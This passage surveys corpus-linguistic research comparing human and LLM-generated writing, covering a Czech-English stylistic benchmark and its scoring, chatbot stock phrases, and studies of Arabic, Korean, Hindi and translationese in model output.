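- **Situation-dependent or explicit** (English, dimension 3). A text at the first end relies on words like *here* and *yesterday*, which readers can only interpret if they know the situation. At the explicit end, the text spells out what it refers to.
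- **General or particular** (Czech, dimension 6). Personal names, numbers and expressions of time pull a text towards the particular end. Coordination (*this and that*) and adjectives with little meaning of their own pull it towards the general end.

The English and Czech dimensions do not correspond because each language had its own factor analysis. The third English dimension is about explicit reference and the third Czech one is about cohesion, so shifts on the two cannot be compared directly. Milička and colleagues had to find a common unit before comparing the languages.

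### The benchmark's formula

Human writers do not keep to one point on a dimension either. In the English corpus, the part of a text after its first 500 words was on average 1.5 points more informational than the opening. The benchmark uses this natural movement as its yardstick. For each dimension:

- **Human change** (I): the human remainder's score minus the human opening's score, text by text
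- **Machine difference** (Δ): the human remainder's score minus the machine continuation's score, text by text
- **Normalised shift** (b): the mean of Δ ÷ the standard error of I
- **Overall score** (B): √(b₁² + b₂² + …), over all dimensions

The standard error measures how much the average of I would typically vary between samples of texts. It is roughly the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of texts, though Milička and colleagues estimated it by drawing repeated samples from their data. The overall score is the Euclidean (straight-line) distance in six or eight dimensions.

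In an invented example with four texts, the scores on one dimension might be:

| Text | Human opening | Human remainder | Machine | I | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | −4 | −1 | 4 |
| D | 7 | 6 | 5 | −1 | 1 |

The mean of Δ is 3. The standard deviation of I is 2, so its standard error is 2 ÷ √4 = 1, and the normalised shift is 3 ÷ 1 = 3. If there are only two dimensions and the normalised shift on the other is 4, the overall score is √(9 + 16) = 5.

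Suppose there were 400 texts instead of four, with the same average difference and spread. The standard errors would be ten times smaller and the overall score would be 50, although the machine's writing would be the same. The scores therefore depend on how certain a shift is as well as how large it is, and they can only be compared directly when the numbers of texts are similar.

The scores also make the differences look larger than they are. On the 676 Czech texts, a score of 40 spread evenly over eight dimensions means a shift on each dimension of about half a standard deviation of the human change. A careful reader might notice a shift of that size, but it is far smaller than forty times the natural variation.

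Because the formula averages the differences first, opposite errors cancel out. A model that made every comedy too solemn and every legal text too chatty could get a perfect score. Milička and colleagues write that texts much more uniform than human ones would also be a failure, but this is visible only in their plots of individual texts, not in the overall score. Nieth and colleagues use a distance that compares whole distributions of features, so it would show a difference between such a model and human writers.

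### What the models did in English

The base version of Llama 3.1 405B had the best English result. Its texts were about as far from the human remainders as the human openings were. Davinci-002, the oldest base model, also did very well, especially on explicit reference, where most other models failed.

Most instruction-tuned models moved in the same directions, as the table shows for both languages.

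| Language | Dimension | Usual direction of the machine texts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1. involved / informational | informational |
| English | 2. narrative / non-narrative | little shift |
| English | 3. situation-dependent / explicit | explicit, often strongly |
| English | 4. persuasive / neutral | no common direction reported |
| English | 5. abstract / non-abstract | non-abstract |
| English | 6. elaborated on the spot / integrated | little shift |
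| Czech | 1. dynamic / static | little shift, no common direction |
| Czech | 2. spontaneous / prepared | little shift, no common direction |
| Czech | 3. more / less cohesion | more cohesion |
| Czech | 4. many / few themes | few themes |
| Czech | 5. more / less address to the reader | less address |
| Czech | 6. general / particular | general |
| Czech | 7. prospective / retrospective | prospective |
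| Czech | 8. attitudinal / factual | factual |

Milička and colleagues compared the chat version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with the version that simply continues text. The two differed on the first two dimensions mainly in fiction, such as romance and mystery, and hardly at all in press and academic texts. The instruction-tuned Llama failed completely on some texts, and these had nearly the same scores whatever their source.

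One source text is a memoir whose author reflects on how often she used to say "Hope so!" Llama's base model continued it in the same tone. GPT-4.5 wrote of "real, deep, soul-sustaining hope", then introduced a husband, Derek, who had caught the virus early.

Nieth and colleagues object that a model that has just read 500 words of a memoir only has to continue the pattern, so the test mainly measures what it learned in pretraining, not whether it knows how a memoir should sound. Their own prompts describe the situation without including the original text, and all seven of their models still failed to match human style in English. Rallapalli, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Stylistic Variation in Human and LLM Writing Across Genres*, counted Biber's features in about 468,000 English texts by people and 11 older models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which mostly received only a title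 and a genre. The chat models again grouped apart from the base models and the humans, with a denser, noun-heavy style. So the finding that tuning moves English away from human style doesn't depend on asking models to continue a text.

Nobody has run the equivalent test on these Czech texts. If Nieth and colleagues are right, the continuation task makes the models' writing look more human than it otherwise would, and a Czech user who only describes the text they want may get something further from human Czech than the benchmark texts are.

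### What they did in Czech

Claude 3 Opus at temperature 1 had the best Czech score, close to 40, which even the worst models in English barely exceeded. In Czech, Gemini 2.0 Flash at temperature 0 and DeepSeek-V3 at temperature 1 matched the human texts on none of the eight dimensions, whereas in English every model matched them on at least one of the six. Newer and larger models were not reliably better.

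The AI-generated Czech texts have fewer names, dates and numbers than the human originals, a narrower range of themes, fewer questions and second-person verbs, and fewer of the small words that soften or strengthen a claim. Some of this resembles the impersonal style that other researchers have found in AI-generated English, although the Czech dimensions come from different features. The Czech texts also use more present and future verbs and fewer past ones.

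Models did best on the first two Czech dimensions, which Marklová and colleagues say explain the largest share of the variation among Czech texts. This is limited evidence that models get the main features of Czech right, because both dimensions may have been easy to match in this test. The first depends mostly on past-tense verbs and adjectives, and the opening 500 words of a novel or report already give a model a strong hint about how often to use them. The second separates speech from writing by features such as filler words and interjections. The human texts in the test were all written, so a model could match most of them on this dimension by not producing fillers.

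### How much of the gap is real

Milička and colleagues conclude that models imitate style less well in Czech than in English. The scores support this less strongly than they seem to, because two features of the calculation push the Czech numbers up. With shifts of the same size:

- Eight dimensions instead of six lengthen the distance by √(8 ÷ 6) ≈ 1.15.
- 676 texts instead of 500 shrink the standard error and raise the score by √(676 ÷ 500) ≈ 1.16.
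- Together they raise it by 1.15 × 1.16 ≈ 1.34, or about a third.

On the English scale, Claude 3 Opus's score of 40 would therefore be about 30, because about a quarter of it comes from the way the benchmark counts. That is still far from what Llama's base model achieved in English, but it no longer puts the best Czech model level with the worst English ones.

Other differences are harder to quantify. The Czech dimensions and test texts both come from Koditex, while the English dimensions date from 1988 and the English test texts from around 2021. The Czech instrument also uses about twice as many features, so it may be better at detecting unusual texts, which would raise the Czech scores even if the models wrote equally well in both languages. The instruction to continue the Czech text was in English, which may also have added to the shift.

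Milička and colleagues also call the human Czech texts more stable, because the differences between openings and remainders were not statistically significant on any dimension. This doesn't settle whether the scoring favours one language. The average change was small, but the scores are measured against the standard error, which depends on how much the changes vary from text to text. Scores would be higher if the standard error were small, but a large standard error would also make the differences less significant.

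However, the Czech average excludes models whose Czech was unusable, including both versions of Llama 3.1, and would be much worse if it counted these failures. The finding that some models missed on every Czech dimension also holds fairly well after the correction. It is harder to miss on all eight dimensions than on all six, although the larger number of texts makes small misses easier to detect.

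The Czech disadvantage is probably real, but the benchmark does not establish its size. The simplest way to estimate it would be to divide each model's Czech score by 1.34 and compare the result with the same model's English score. This would take little work, because Milička and colleagues have published the detailed results and the scripts. The comparison should leave out the base models, because some are good in English but none are good in Czech.

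### Base models and temperature in Czech

In English, the base models were closer to human style than most of the tuned ones, as Reinhart and colleagues also found. Milička and colleagues could not repeat the comparison for Czech, because neither Llama's base model nor davinci-002 wrote usable Czech. That left GPT-3.5 Turbo in completion mode, which continues a text without instructions. It isn't a true base model, because OpenAI had already tuned it.

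Its overall style score in Czech was close to that of the ordinary chat version, but this is weak evidence that tuning makes little difference in Czech, because the model's Czech was faulty. Its most frequent four-word sequence, which occurred 80 times, means roughly "unfruitful of the Czech Republic". The conjecture that tuning carries English habits into Czech remains untested here.

Milička and colleagues write that no truly functional base model exists for Czech, but they tested only a few models, the latest released in July 2024. Linguists could run the same test on base models from other companies, such as Mistral.

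The system prompt had different effects in the two languages. With ChatGPT's long system prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked near the bottom in English but in the top quarter in Czech. In both languages, its style was then closer to that of the newer GPT-4 models than to its own style with the short prompt.

Milička and colleagues found that temperature had no systematic effect on the dimensions in either language. They used a cluster analysis, which groups models with similar shifts, and in English the same model at two temperatures usually ended up in the same group. One of the exceptions was GPT-3.5 Turbo in completion mode, which did well in English at temperature 1 but came second to last at temperature 0. Rallapalli and colleagues similarly found that the choice of model affected style more than the method of picking the next token, again with exceptions.

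The Czech analysis leaves out the models that fell into endless repetition at temperature 0, so it shows only that temperature matters little for models that can write Czech at that setting.

### Which models the results cover

The profile page *Anna Marklová* lists the benchmark article as published in 2026 in the *International Journal of Corpus Linguistics*, with "linguistic variation" instead of "stylistic variation" in the title. On the benchmark's website, the Czech National Corpus' *Interpretable benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, visitors can click on a model's result for one dimension to see every text as a point in a plot.

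The corpora behind it had not grown as of August 2026. The Czech National Corpus' pages *AI-Brown* and *AI-Koditex* still described version 1 of the English corpus, dated July 2025, and version 1 of the Czech one. The newest model in either is GPT-4.5, although Milička and colleagues had announced GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 for later versions. Studying how 2026 models write Czech would therefore require generating new texts.

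### Formulaic phrases

The dimensions leave out the set phrases that many people associate with chatbots. In English, the best known is probably *a testament to the*. Milička and colleagues found it 163 times per million words and punctuation marks in the machine corpus and never in the human one. The shorter *testament to* occurred 222 times per million in the machine texts and 7 in the human ones. The human corpus has only about a million words, so the longer phrase might turn up a few times in a larger sample, but the difference would still be very large.

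The phrase is common in tuned models from several companies and rare or absent in base models. Milička and colleagues suggest that such phrases spread from one model to the next because companies tune their models partly on text that other models wrote. The pattern is consistent with this explanation, but nobody outside the companies can check it.

The most frequent four-word sequence in the Czech machine corpus, *a to je to* ("and that is the"), occurs 346 times per million. The most frequent in the human corpus, *bez ohledu na to* ("regardless"), occurs about 15 times per million. Taken at face value, these figures would make machine Czech more than twenty times as formulaic as human Czech.

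Most of that comes from one model. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced 5,966 of the 7,393 occurrences, because it tended to fall into repetition in Czech:

- All models: 7,393 occurrences in about 21.4 million words and punctuation marks ≈ 346 per million
- Without Gemini 2.0 Flash: 1,427 in about 18.2 million ≈ 78 per million
- Also without Gemini 2.0 Pro and DeepSeek-V3: 425 in about 13.3 million ≈ 32 per million

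The phrase is not among the ten most frequent in the human corpus, so people use it at most about 7 times per million. Even the last figure is therefore several times the human rate, though the gap is much smaller than for the first.

The human and machine texts in this comparison are not matched. The human ranking uses all of Koditex, which includes conversation and translated novels. In the crime novels, for example, 84% of the words are translated, according to the Czech National Corpus (*The Koditex Corpus*). The machine texts only continue written Czech originals. The second and third most frequent human sequences are two spellings of "I think that", probably because of the conversations.

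The figures do not show that machine Czech is more formulaic than machine English, although Milička and colleagues suggest that it is. They chose the English phrase *a testament to the* because it was famous, but found the Czech phrase by searching for the most frequent one. A fair comparison would need English phrases ranked by frequency too.

The phrases further down the Czech list are better evidence, because no single model accounts for them. *Ať už jde o* ("whether it is about") occurs 71 times per million overall, with GPT-4 Turbo at 178, DeepSeek-V3 at 144 and two Claude models at 113 each. *Je důležité si uvědomit* ("it is important to realise") is just as frequent and will be familiar to readers of chatbot English. Other entries come from a model departing from its task. GPT-4 produced 431 of the 990 occurrences of *je váš názor na* ("is your opinion on"), a question an assistant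 asks a user, and GPT-4o wrote the newspaper phrase "24 continuation from p." 291 times.

GPT-4.5 was among the least formulaic models, but *ať už jde o* still occurs about 60 times per million in its Czech texts, four times as often as the most common sequence in the human texts. It is also the most common four-word sequence in the Czech texts of GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so models from competing companies share a stock phrase in Czech too.

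## Stylistic studies of single languages

Milička and colleagues could compare Czech with English because they built both corpora in the same way. Most research on machine-generated text in other languages covers one language and compares it with English only through other people's results, but it also counts features that English lacks, such as Korean speech levels. Much of this work is done by people who build detectors (programs that classify a text as human-written or machine-generated) and look for signs their programs can use. Why a sign works hardly matters for detection, but a linguist has to ask whether it comes from the model or from something else, such as the length of the texts or the age of the human writers.

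### Arabic abstracts, reviews and tweets

*The Arabic AI Fingerprint* (Al-Shaibani and Ahmed, 2025) used 3,000 abstracts published in Algerian journals between 2010 and 2022, and 3,500 book and hotel reviews. The models were GPT-4, Llama 3.1, and two built mainly for Arabic, ALLaM and Jais. Each model wrote abstracts from the title alone, wrote them from the title and about 400 words of the paper, and polished the human abstracts. They polished the reviews but did not generate new ones.

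In the abstracts, the models repeated a few words far more than the human authors did. Dividing the published word counts by the approximate size of each collection gives these rates for *al-dirāsa*, "the study":

| Abstracts | *al-dirāsa* per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| Human | 5.5 |
| GPT-4, polishing the human abstract | 8 |
| GPT-4, from the title alone | 17 |
| ALLaM, polishing the human abstract | 11 |
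| ALLaM, from the title alone | 29 |

Llama preferred *al-baḥth*, "the research", which it used about 26 times per 1,000 words when it had only the title, compared with about 2 in the human abstracts. Al-Shaibani and Ahmed take such figures as a sign of a narrower vocabulary, but a model that has only a title also has no findings to report and can do little more than say that the study aims to analyse something. "Expected" was one of ALLaM's most frequent words under this prompt. The human authors often wrote "Algeria" and "Algerian", but "Algeria" was among the models' frequent words only when they could see the paper or the original abstract. The excess that remains after polishing, roughly one and a half to two times the human rate, is better evidence of a habit.

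The reviews differed more in length than in vocabulary. The human reviews averaged 867 words, while the polished versions averaged between 225 (Llama) and 627 (ALLaM), although the prompt asked the models to stay close to the original length. Al-Shaibani and Ahmed also report that word frequencies fall more steeply in most of the models' reviews. The difference is small, with the most frequent word occurring 3.2 times as often as the tenth in the human reviews and 3.4 to 4.1 times as often in the models' reviews.

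The Arabic phrase *bi-shakl*, "in a … manner", forms adverbs, as in *bi-shakl sarīʿ*, "in a quick manner". It is among the ten most frequent words in the reviews by ALLaM, GPT-4 and Jais, at 1.0 to 1.7 per 1,000 words, but not in the human reviews, where its rate must be below 0.9. *ALHD* (Khairallah and Zubiaga, 2025) similarly found, in a different dataset, that GPT-3.5 tended to use linking words and phrases like "in a way" and "such as".

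Their collection is much larger, with about 101,000 human texts from news sites, Twitter and review sites, and the same number from each of three models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Command-R. The prompt asked for a new text on the same topic, in the same dialect and of similar length. The most frequent human words included some typical of news, such as "during", "the year" and "million". Gemini and Command-R had conversational and dialect words near the top, such as *illi* ("which"), a word formal Arabic doesn't use. This is the opposite of the formal drift in English. It may mean that the newer models exaggerate a dialect when asked for it. But the lists pool long news articles with short tweets, so a model that wrote longer tweets than people do would also look more conversational.

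#### Word structure and vowel marks

Arabic builds related words by fitting vowels around a set of consonants, the root. The root *k-t-b* gives *kitāb*, "book", and *kātib*, "writer", both frequent in the reviews. Arabic also attaches articles, conjunctions and pronouns to words, so *wa-sa-yaktubūnahā*, "and they will write it", is a single written word. Al-Shaibani and Ahmed counted each string between spaces as a word, which makes *al-dirāsa*, "the study", and *dirāsa*, "a study", different words. Their figures therefore don't distinguish a model that uses few roots from one that uses few forms of the same root.

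Most Arabic texts leave out the short vowels, which writers can add as small marks above and below the letters. Khairallah and Zubiaga cite *jamal*, "camel", and *jumal*, "sentences", which look identical without the marks. Writers can also stretch a word with a connecting stroke called *kashida* or *tatweel* without changing its meaning. Both are matters of style, and models might well handle them differently from people. Al-Shaibani and Ahmed asked the models to keep any vowel marks in the reviews but did not count the marks, and they removed the stretching strokes from the human reviews before the comparison.

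Punctuation explains little of the difference between human and AI-generated Arabic. In *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (2026), Alsadhan trained a classifier on 1,335 human texts in formal Arabic and 3,000 that six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, generated between December 2024 and March 2025. The models were told to write texts that reflected a personality trait and were about as long as the human ones. The classifier scored 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.93 after Alsadhan deleted all punctuation. The wording must therefore differ too, but the score doesn't show how. Alsadhan did not count features in Arabic, because the samples for each trait were small and the usual readability formulas are made for English.

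### Korean commas and spaces

*KatFishNet* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced KatFish, the first dedicated collection of human and AI-generated texts in Korean. The 470 human texts are 181 argumentative essays by schoolchildren, 189 poems and 100 abstracts of papers on language technology from 2016 to 2018. GPT-4o, Solar (from the Korean company Upstage), Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 70B wrote texts of the same kinds. For the essays, the models received the pupils' questions and an instruction to write like a pupil of the same school level.

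The clearest difference concerns commas:

| Sentences with at least one comma | Human | Models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 26% | 61% | 2.3 |
| Poems | 27% | 43% | 1.6 |
| Abstracts | 47% | 65% | 1.4 |

The reason is probably that many Korean verb endings function like English conjunctions. In *biga ojiman ganda*, "it is raining, but I am going", the "but" is the ending *-jiman* on the verb "come". An English writer would usually put a comma there, but a Korean writer usually doesn't need one. In the essays, the models put a comma after 20% of such endings and the pupils after 4%. In the abstracts, the figures were 28% and 13%. The models also tended to add a comma after words like *geurigo*, "and", and *geureona*, "however", where it is natural to leave it out, according to the Korean spelling guidelines. Park and colleagues suspect that English punctuation influenced the models,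 since English dominates the training data. That is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by comparing models trained on different shares of English text.

Park and colleagues also report that the models place their commas later in the sentence and use them between more varied kinds of words. These two findings are doubtful, because sentences without a comma seem to have counted as zero. The variety scores, 24 for human essays and 59 for machine ones, are almost the same as the percentages of sentences that have a comma. If position was averaged in the same way, the models would use commas more often but not later, since in essay sentences with a comma, it comes about 34% of the way through in the human texts and 30% in the machine texts.

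Korean puts spaces between phrases rather than between all words, and the rules have many exceptions. A "bound noun" can't stand alone but still needs a space before it, as *su* ("way") does in *hal su itda* ("can do", literally "a way to do exists"), though people often write *halsu itda*. With some helping verbs, the standard form has a space but writers may leave it out, so "try eating" can be *meogeo boda* or *meogeoboda*.

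In the essays and poems, the models inserted these spaces more consistently than the human writers did. The models' essays hardly varied in the share of bound nouns with a space before them. The difference was smallest in the abstracts, which adult researchers wrote. The writers' ages may matter a good deal, since 69 of the 181 essays came from elementary school pupils and people under 20 wrote 135 of the 189 poems. The comparison therefore partly measures how well children know the spacing rules. A model that has to write as a pupil doesn't imitate pupils' inconsistent spacing, which is a real difference from human writing but not evidence about how adults write Korean.

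Park and colleagues also found that human essays use more varied sequences of word classes, such as noun-particle-verb. They measured variety as the number of different sequences divided by the total number of sequences. This ratio falls as texts get longer, as the type-token ratio does, and the GPT-4o essays averaged 268 spaced units, against 152 for the human essays. Some of the difference must therefore come from length alone.

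Before their analysis, Park and colleagues removed outputs that repeated the prompt, contained repetitive nonsense or were not in Korean. This left only 17 of Qwen2's 100 abstracts and 88 of Llama's 181 essays, so the figures for these two models describe only their better outputs.

### Korean verb endings and speech levels

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Beyond Surface Cues*, argue that the comma and length differences in KatFish make detection look easier than it is. Their own collection, KoLING, contains student essays, abstracts and newspaper editorials, along with texts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Solar Pro 3, Qwen2.5 32B and Mistral Small 24B. They adjusted the punctuation to resemble the human texts and selected texts of matching length, then tested Park and colleagues' comma-based detector. On essays written from scratch, the probability that it ranked a machine text as more machine-like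 than a human one was 0.74, compared with 0.96 on KatFish. On abstracts it was 0.53, little better than guessing, compared with 0.74 on KatFish.

The result is useful for detectors, but it doesn't show that the comma difference in KatFish was an accident, because Kim and Lee removed that difference to find out what remained. Korean readers who notice too many commas in a chatbot's essay are noticing a real difference from human writing.

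Kim and Lee's own detector uses 47 features, among them Park and colleagues' five comma measures, at five levels of language:

- **Sound and spelling.** Korean spelling often differs from pronunciation, and people make mistakes that models avoid. One human writer spelled "success rate" *seonggong-yul* instead of the standard *seonggong-ryul*.
- **Word structure.** The models use fewer of the rarer particles (the small markers after nouns, such as *-i* for the subject) and fewer of the rarer verb endings. Their spacing is also more regular.
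- **Sentence structure.** The models' sentences are more uniform in length.
- **Word combinations.** Human writers tend to choose more idiomatic pairs of noun and verb, and the models more general ones.
- **Speech level.** The models tend to stay in one formal style.

English has nothing quite like Korean sentence endings, which normally express the writer's relation to the reader. "Goes" can be *gamnida* (formal and polite), *gayo* (polite but relaxed), *ganda* (the plain style of most books and newspapers) or *ga* (casual). In one of Kim and Lee's examples, a person begins a sentence about not knowing what others feel with *geunde*, a conversational "but", and ends it with *eopseoyo*, "there is not". When asked to revise the passage, GPT-4o changed these to the formal *geureona* and *eopseumnida*. The meaning is almost the same, but the writer now sounds as if they were making an announcement.

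Kim and Lee found that word structure was the most useful single level of analysis for detection in all three genres, as one might expect in an agglutinative language. The share of formal connecting words helped distinguish models from people in both essays and editorials. In abstracts, every feature made only a small difference, probably because the genre leaves little room for personal style. Kim and Lee also told the models to use the plain style in abstracts and editorials, so the models' preference for a formal polite level could appear mainly in the essays.

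Verb endings also differ between human and AI-generated Korean poems. In *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features*, Park, Yu and Kim (2026) added poems by GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and two smaller Korean models to the 189 human poems in KatFish. They found that human poets vary the forms at the ends of lines, and the lengths of the lines, more than the models do. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 ended about 36% of their lines with a connective such as *-go*, "and", or *-jiman*, "but". Human poets did so in 21% of lines and more often relied on the line break to make the connection.

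The researchers then wrote these differences into the prompt, asking for fewer connectives, more varied endings, uneven lines, freer spacing and the same length as the reference poem. The share of connective endings fell to 25%, closing 72% of the gap. Five native speakers majoring in Korean literature ranked poems by how naturally they read as human poetry. Out of a possible 80, the average totals were 26 for GPT-5.2's ordinary poems, 45 for the guided ones and 49 for the human ones. The judges agreed only weakly, but all five preferred the guided poems to the ordinary ones.

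The share of spaces fell only slightly, from 24.3% of characters before the change to 23.6% after it, compared with 18.9% in the human poems. This share depends on line breaks as well as spelling, because a line break often replaces a space. Still, the contrast suggests that prompting easily changes some features of a model's Korean but not others.

### Hindi and its script

*TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (Agrahari, Kumar and Singh, 2026) compares human Hindi from news, Wikipedia, question-and-answer pairs and student essays with text from eight models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Sarvam-1, a model for Indian languages. The SHAKTI dataset, with 83,900 human texts and 503,400 machine texts, is far larger than the Korean collections. However, the comparison has a serious flaw, because the human texts average only 29 words, in little more than one sentence, while the machine texts average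 between 115 and 773 words.

| Measure | Human | Eight models | Effect of text length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | 0.84 | 0.40–0.60 | A ratio of this kind falls in longer texts |
| Variation in sentence length | 4.2 | 5.8–9.2 | A one-sentence text has no variation |
| Punctuation marks per text | 3.5 | 12–100 | Per 100 words: 12 for humans, 10–13 for models |
| Share of function words | 20% | 9–17% | Little direct effect |

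Agrahari and colleagues interpret the larger number of punctuation marks as a sign of a more formal or technical tone, but the difference almost disappears when the counts are divided by the number of words. The lower share of function words is the only finding in the table that text length doesn't obviously explain, and it agrees with what Dentella and colleagues found for ChatGPT's English. The lower share could still come from the difference in genre, because a short question has a different mix of words from an article.

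Sentence length is hard to interpret too. In one table, Mistral's sentences average 40 words and the human ones 27. But Mistral's texts average 773 words and 58 sentences, or about 13 words per sentence. Averaging the texts' mean sentence lengths can give a different figure from dividing total words by total sentences, but the gap is rarely this large.

Programs made for the Latin alphabet may not recognise the vowel signs of Devanagari, the script of Hindi, as parts of words. A Devanagari consonant letter includes the vowel *a* unless the writer adds one of these signs, which computers store as separate characters. The letter *ka*, for example, becomes *ki*, *kī* or *ku* with a small mark before, after, above or below it. Agrahari and colleagues' program classified 139 of the 171 characters in an average human text as "special characters", so it probably counted ordinary Hindi letters as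 special.

Their counts of vowel signs are also unreliable, so they are no evidence that the models use these signs differently. The texts from ChatGPT (GPT-5) average 895 characters, of which 522 are counted as vowel signs. Each sign attaches to a consonant, so vowel signs can hardly make up more than half of a text.

The Hindi full stop is a vertical stroke called the *danda*, though some writers use the Western dot. A preference for one or the other would be an easy sign to look for, but a total punctuation count can't reveal it. Agrahari and colleagues also removed sentences in other languages from both the human and AI-generated texts. That makes sense for testing a Hindi detector, but it deletes some of the switching into English that many Hindi speakers do and that a model might do less.

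Anabtawi's *A Stylometric and Statistical Pipeline for Urdu AI-Generated Text Classification* measures repeated words, punctuation density and formal function words to identify machine-generated Urdu. These features suggest a style much like that of machine-generated English, but the classifier also used character sequences, so a good score would not show that each feature distinguishes machine-generated Urdu.

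### Russian, Chinese and French

Large collections of texts also exist in these languages, mostly for training and testing detectors. Agrahari and colleagues list RuATD, with 215,000 Russian texts, HC3, with English and Chinese answers by people and ChatGPT, and a French version of HC3 with 54,000 texts. These collections are a good source for counting features, but a detector's score alone doesn't show which features differ or in what direction. Kirichenko's Russian corpus includes 22 stylistic features, but most of its human and machine texts belong to different genres. The six-language study in Terčon and Dobrovoljc's survey, which found no difference in parts of speech, covered both Chinese and Russian.

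### How the results compare with English

The table compares the findings with the English pattern. The English finding on sentence length, which Al-Shaibani and Ahmed cite from *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, is that people vary their sentence length more than models do.

| Feature of machine text | English | Other languages | Does the English finding recur? |
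|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Usually less varied, with exceptions | Heavy repetition of a few words in Arabic abstracts; fewer rare particles and endings in Korean | Partly; the Hindi figures are no use because of length |
| Sentence length | More uniform | More uniform in Korean prose, as are line lengths in poems | Yes in Korean; the reversal in Hindi comes from one-sentence human texts |
| Tone | More formal and impersonal | More formal endings and connecting words in Korean; more dialect words from Gemini and Command-R in Arabic | Yes in Korean; possibly reversed in Arabic |
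| Function words | Results conflict | A smaller share in Hindi | Agrees with some English studies |
| Following the rules | Fewer errors than human writers (GPT-3.5) | More regular spacing and spelling in Korean | Yes, in a form specific to Korean |
| Commas after connective verb endings | No such endings | Two to five times as frequent in Korean | Korean only |
| Vowel marks and stretched letters | None | Not counted in Arabic | Unknown |

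The most consistent finding is that models are more regular than people in following spelling rules, keeping to one level of formality and writing sentences of similar length. This regularity is visible in more places in Korean than in English. However, most of the evidence comes from one language.

The evidence that some differences reverse is mostly weak. The higher variation in Hindi sentence length results from the study design, and the dialect words in Arabic may too. Text length differs in both directions, with shorter reviews in Arabic and longer essays in Korean, but it depends so much on the prompt and the model that little can be concluded from it about the languages.

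### Genre, prompt and model

Each of these studies could have produced a different contrast with English if the researchers had chosen other texts. In KatFish, the comma ratio drops from 2.3 in children's essays to 1.4 in researchers' abstracts, though the language and the models are the same. Researchers who had only the essays would conclude that Korean is very unlike English in this respect, but they might hardly mention commas if they had only the abstracts.

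The prompt matters about as much. In the Arabic abstracts, GPT-4 used "the study" three times as often as humans did when it wrote from the title, and one and a half times as often when it polished an existing abstract. Most of the other studies give each model only one kind of task per genre, so they can't separate the model's habits from the effects of the prompt.

An average over several models can also hide one unusual model. Park, Yu and Kim found that the excess commas in KatFish's AI-generated poems come mainly from Qwen2. A detector based on commas ranked Qwen2's poems correctly against human ones 93% of the time, but only 59 to 63% of the time for Solar, Llama, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. The excess therefore reflects one 2024 model more than machine-written Korean poetry in general.

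Even a study of two languages doesn't necessarily solve these problems. Alsadhan used the same six models in English and Arabic, and removing punctuation lowered the classifier's score by 0.05 in English and 0.02 in Arabic. This difference may come from the kind of text rather than the language. The English texts are short and express emotions, and the models wrote theirs as tweets, while the Arabic texts are two to three times as long, use formal language, and express personality traits.

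## Tests for traces of translation

Park and colleagues suspected that the extra commas in machine-written Korean come from English, but they did not test this. Other researchers have tested for English influence by checking whether a model's text resembles a translation. If a chatbot's German is closer to German translated from English than to text originally written in German, English has probably affected it, either through the training text or inside the model.

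### What translation does to a text

Even a good translation differs slightly from text originally written in the same language. In 1986, the Swedish linguist Martin Gellerstam described such differences in Swedish novels translated from English, and researchers now call them *translationese*. A text can read well and still have these traces, because most of them are shifts in how often ordinary words and constructions occur.

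Some of the traces come from translating as such. Translators tend to simplify, to spell out what the original left implicit and to prefer conventional wording, whatever language they work from. The others are interference, meaning habits of the source language that carry over into the translation. Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann (2026), in *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation*, give examples from Swedish:

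- "A silly thing happened" becomes *en fånig sak hände*, with a noun for "thing". The more idiomatic Swedish is *något fånigt hände*, "something silly happened".
- "I am a translator" becomes *jag är en översättare*, although Swedish normally has no article before an occupation: *jag är översättare*.

Interference is better evidence of English influence than simple vocabulary is. A model might use simple vocabulary for reasons unrelated to translation, as some models do in English, so a test that relies on it could misclassify plain writing as translated.

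### A classifier that learns from human translations

Valentini and colleagues tested two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, in English, German, Spanish, Greek and Pashto. The test has four steps:

1. They collected texts by native speakers and human translations into the same language. Except for Pashto, these are speeches from Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament from 1996 to 2012. They cut the speeches into pieces of about 2,000 words and punctuation marks so that length would not give the class away.
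2. They counted features that earlier research had linked to translation, such as the frequency of each function word, sequences of word classes and average sentence length. They avoided features that depend on meaning, because a program could use these to sort the texts by topic.
3. They trained a classifier, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the weighted counts. If the sum is above a threshold, the classifier labels the text as translated.
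4. They had the models write new texts and ran the classifier on them. For the Europarl languages, each prompt contained the first sentence of a speech and asked for a continuation in the same style.

The classifier was trained only on texts produced by people. *Machine translationese of large language models* (2026) reports that a program can tell language models' translations from human ones with an F1 score of 93% (a measure that reflects both missed cases and false alarms). A classifier trained on machine translations might therefore have learned to detect signs of machine output rather than signs of translation.

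The table shows how well each classifier worked on human texts it had not seen, and how often it recognised the two models' translations of human originals.

| Language | Human texts classified correctly | Gemini's translations recognised | Llama's translations recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 99.79% | 100% | 100% |
| Spanish | 99.81% | 99.6% | 95.3% |
| Greek | 99.95% | 100% | 92.2% |
| English | 99.36% | 92.8% | 93.1% |
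| Pashto | 87.50% | 83.0% | 78.0% |

### The results in German and Spanish

When the models wrote directly in German, the classifier labelled 60.2% of Gemini's texts and 37.6% of Llama's as translated. In Spanish, the figures were 56.6% and 34.7%. It also labelled some of the models' English texts as translated, but considerably fewer, so a general machine style can explain only part of the German and Spanish results.

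The 60.2% figure for Gemini's German is the share of texts that scored above the threshold, not the amount of translationese in them. A text just above the threshold counts as much as a word-for-word translation. The classifier also has only two labels, so it has to give one of them even to a text that resembles neither human originals nor human translations.

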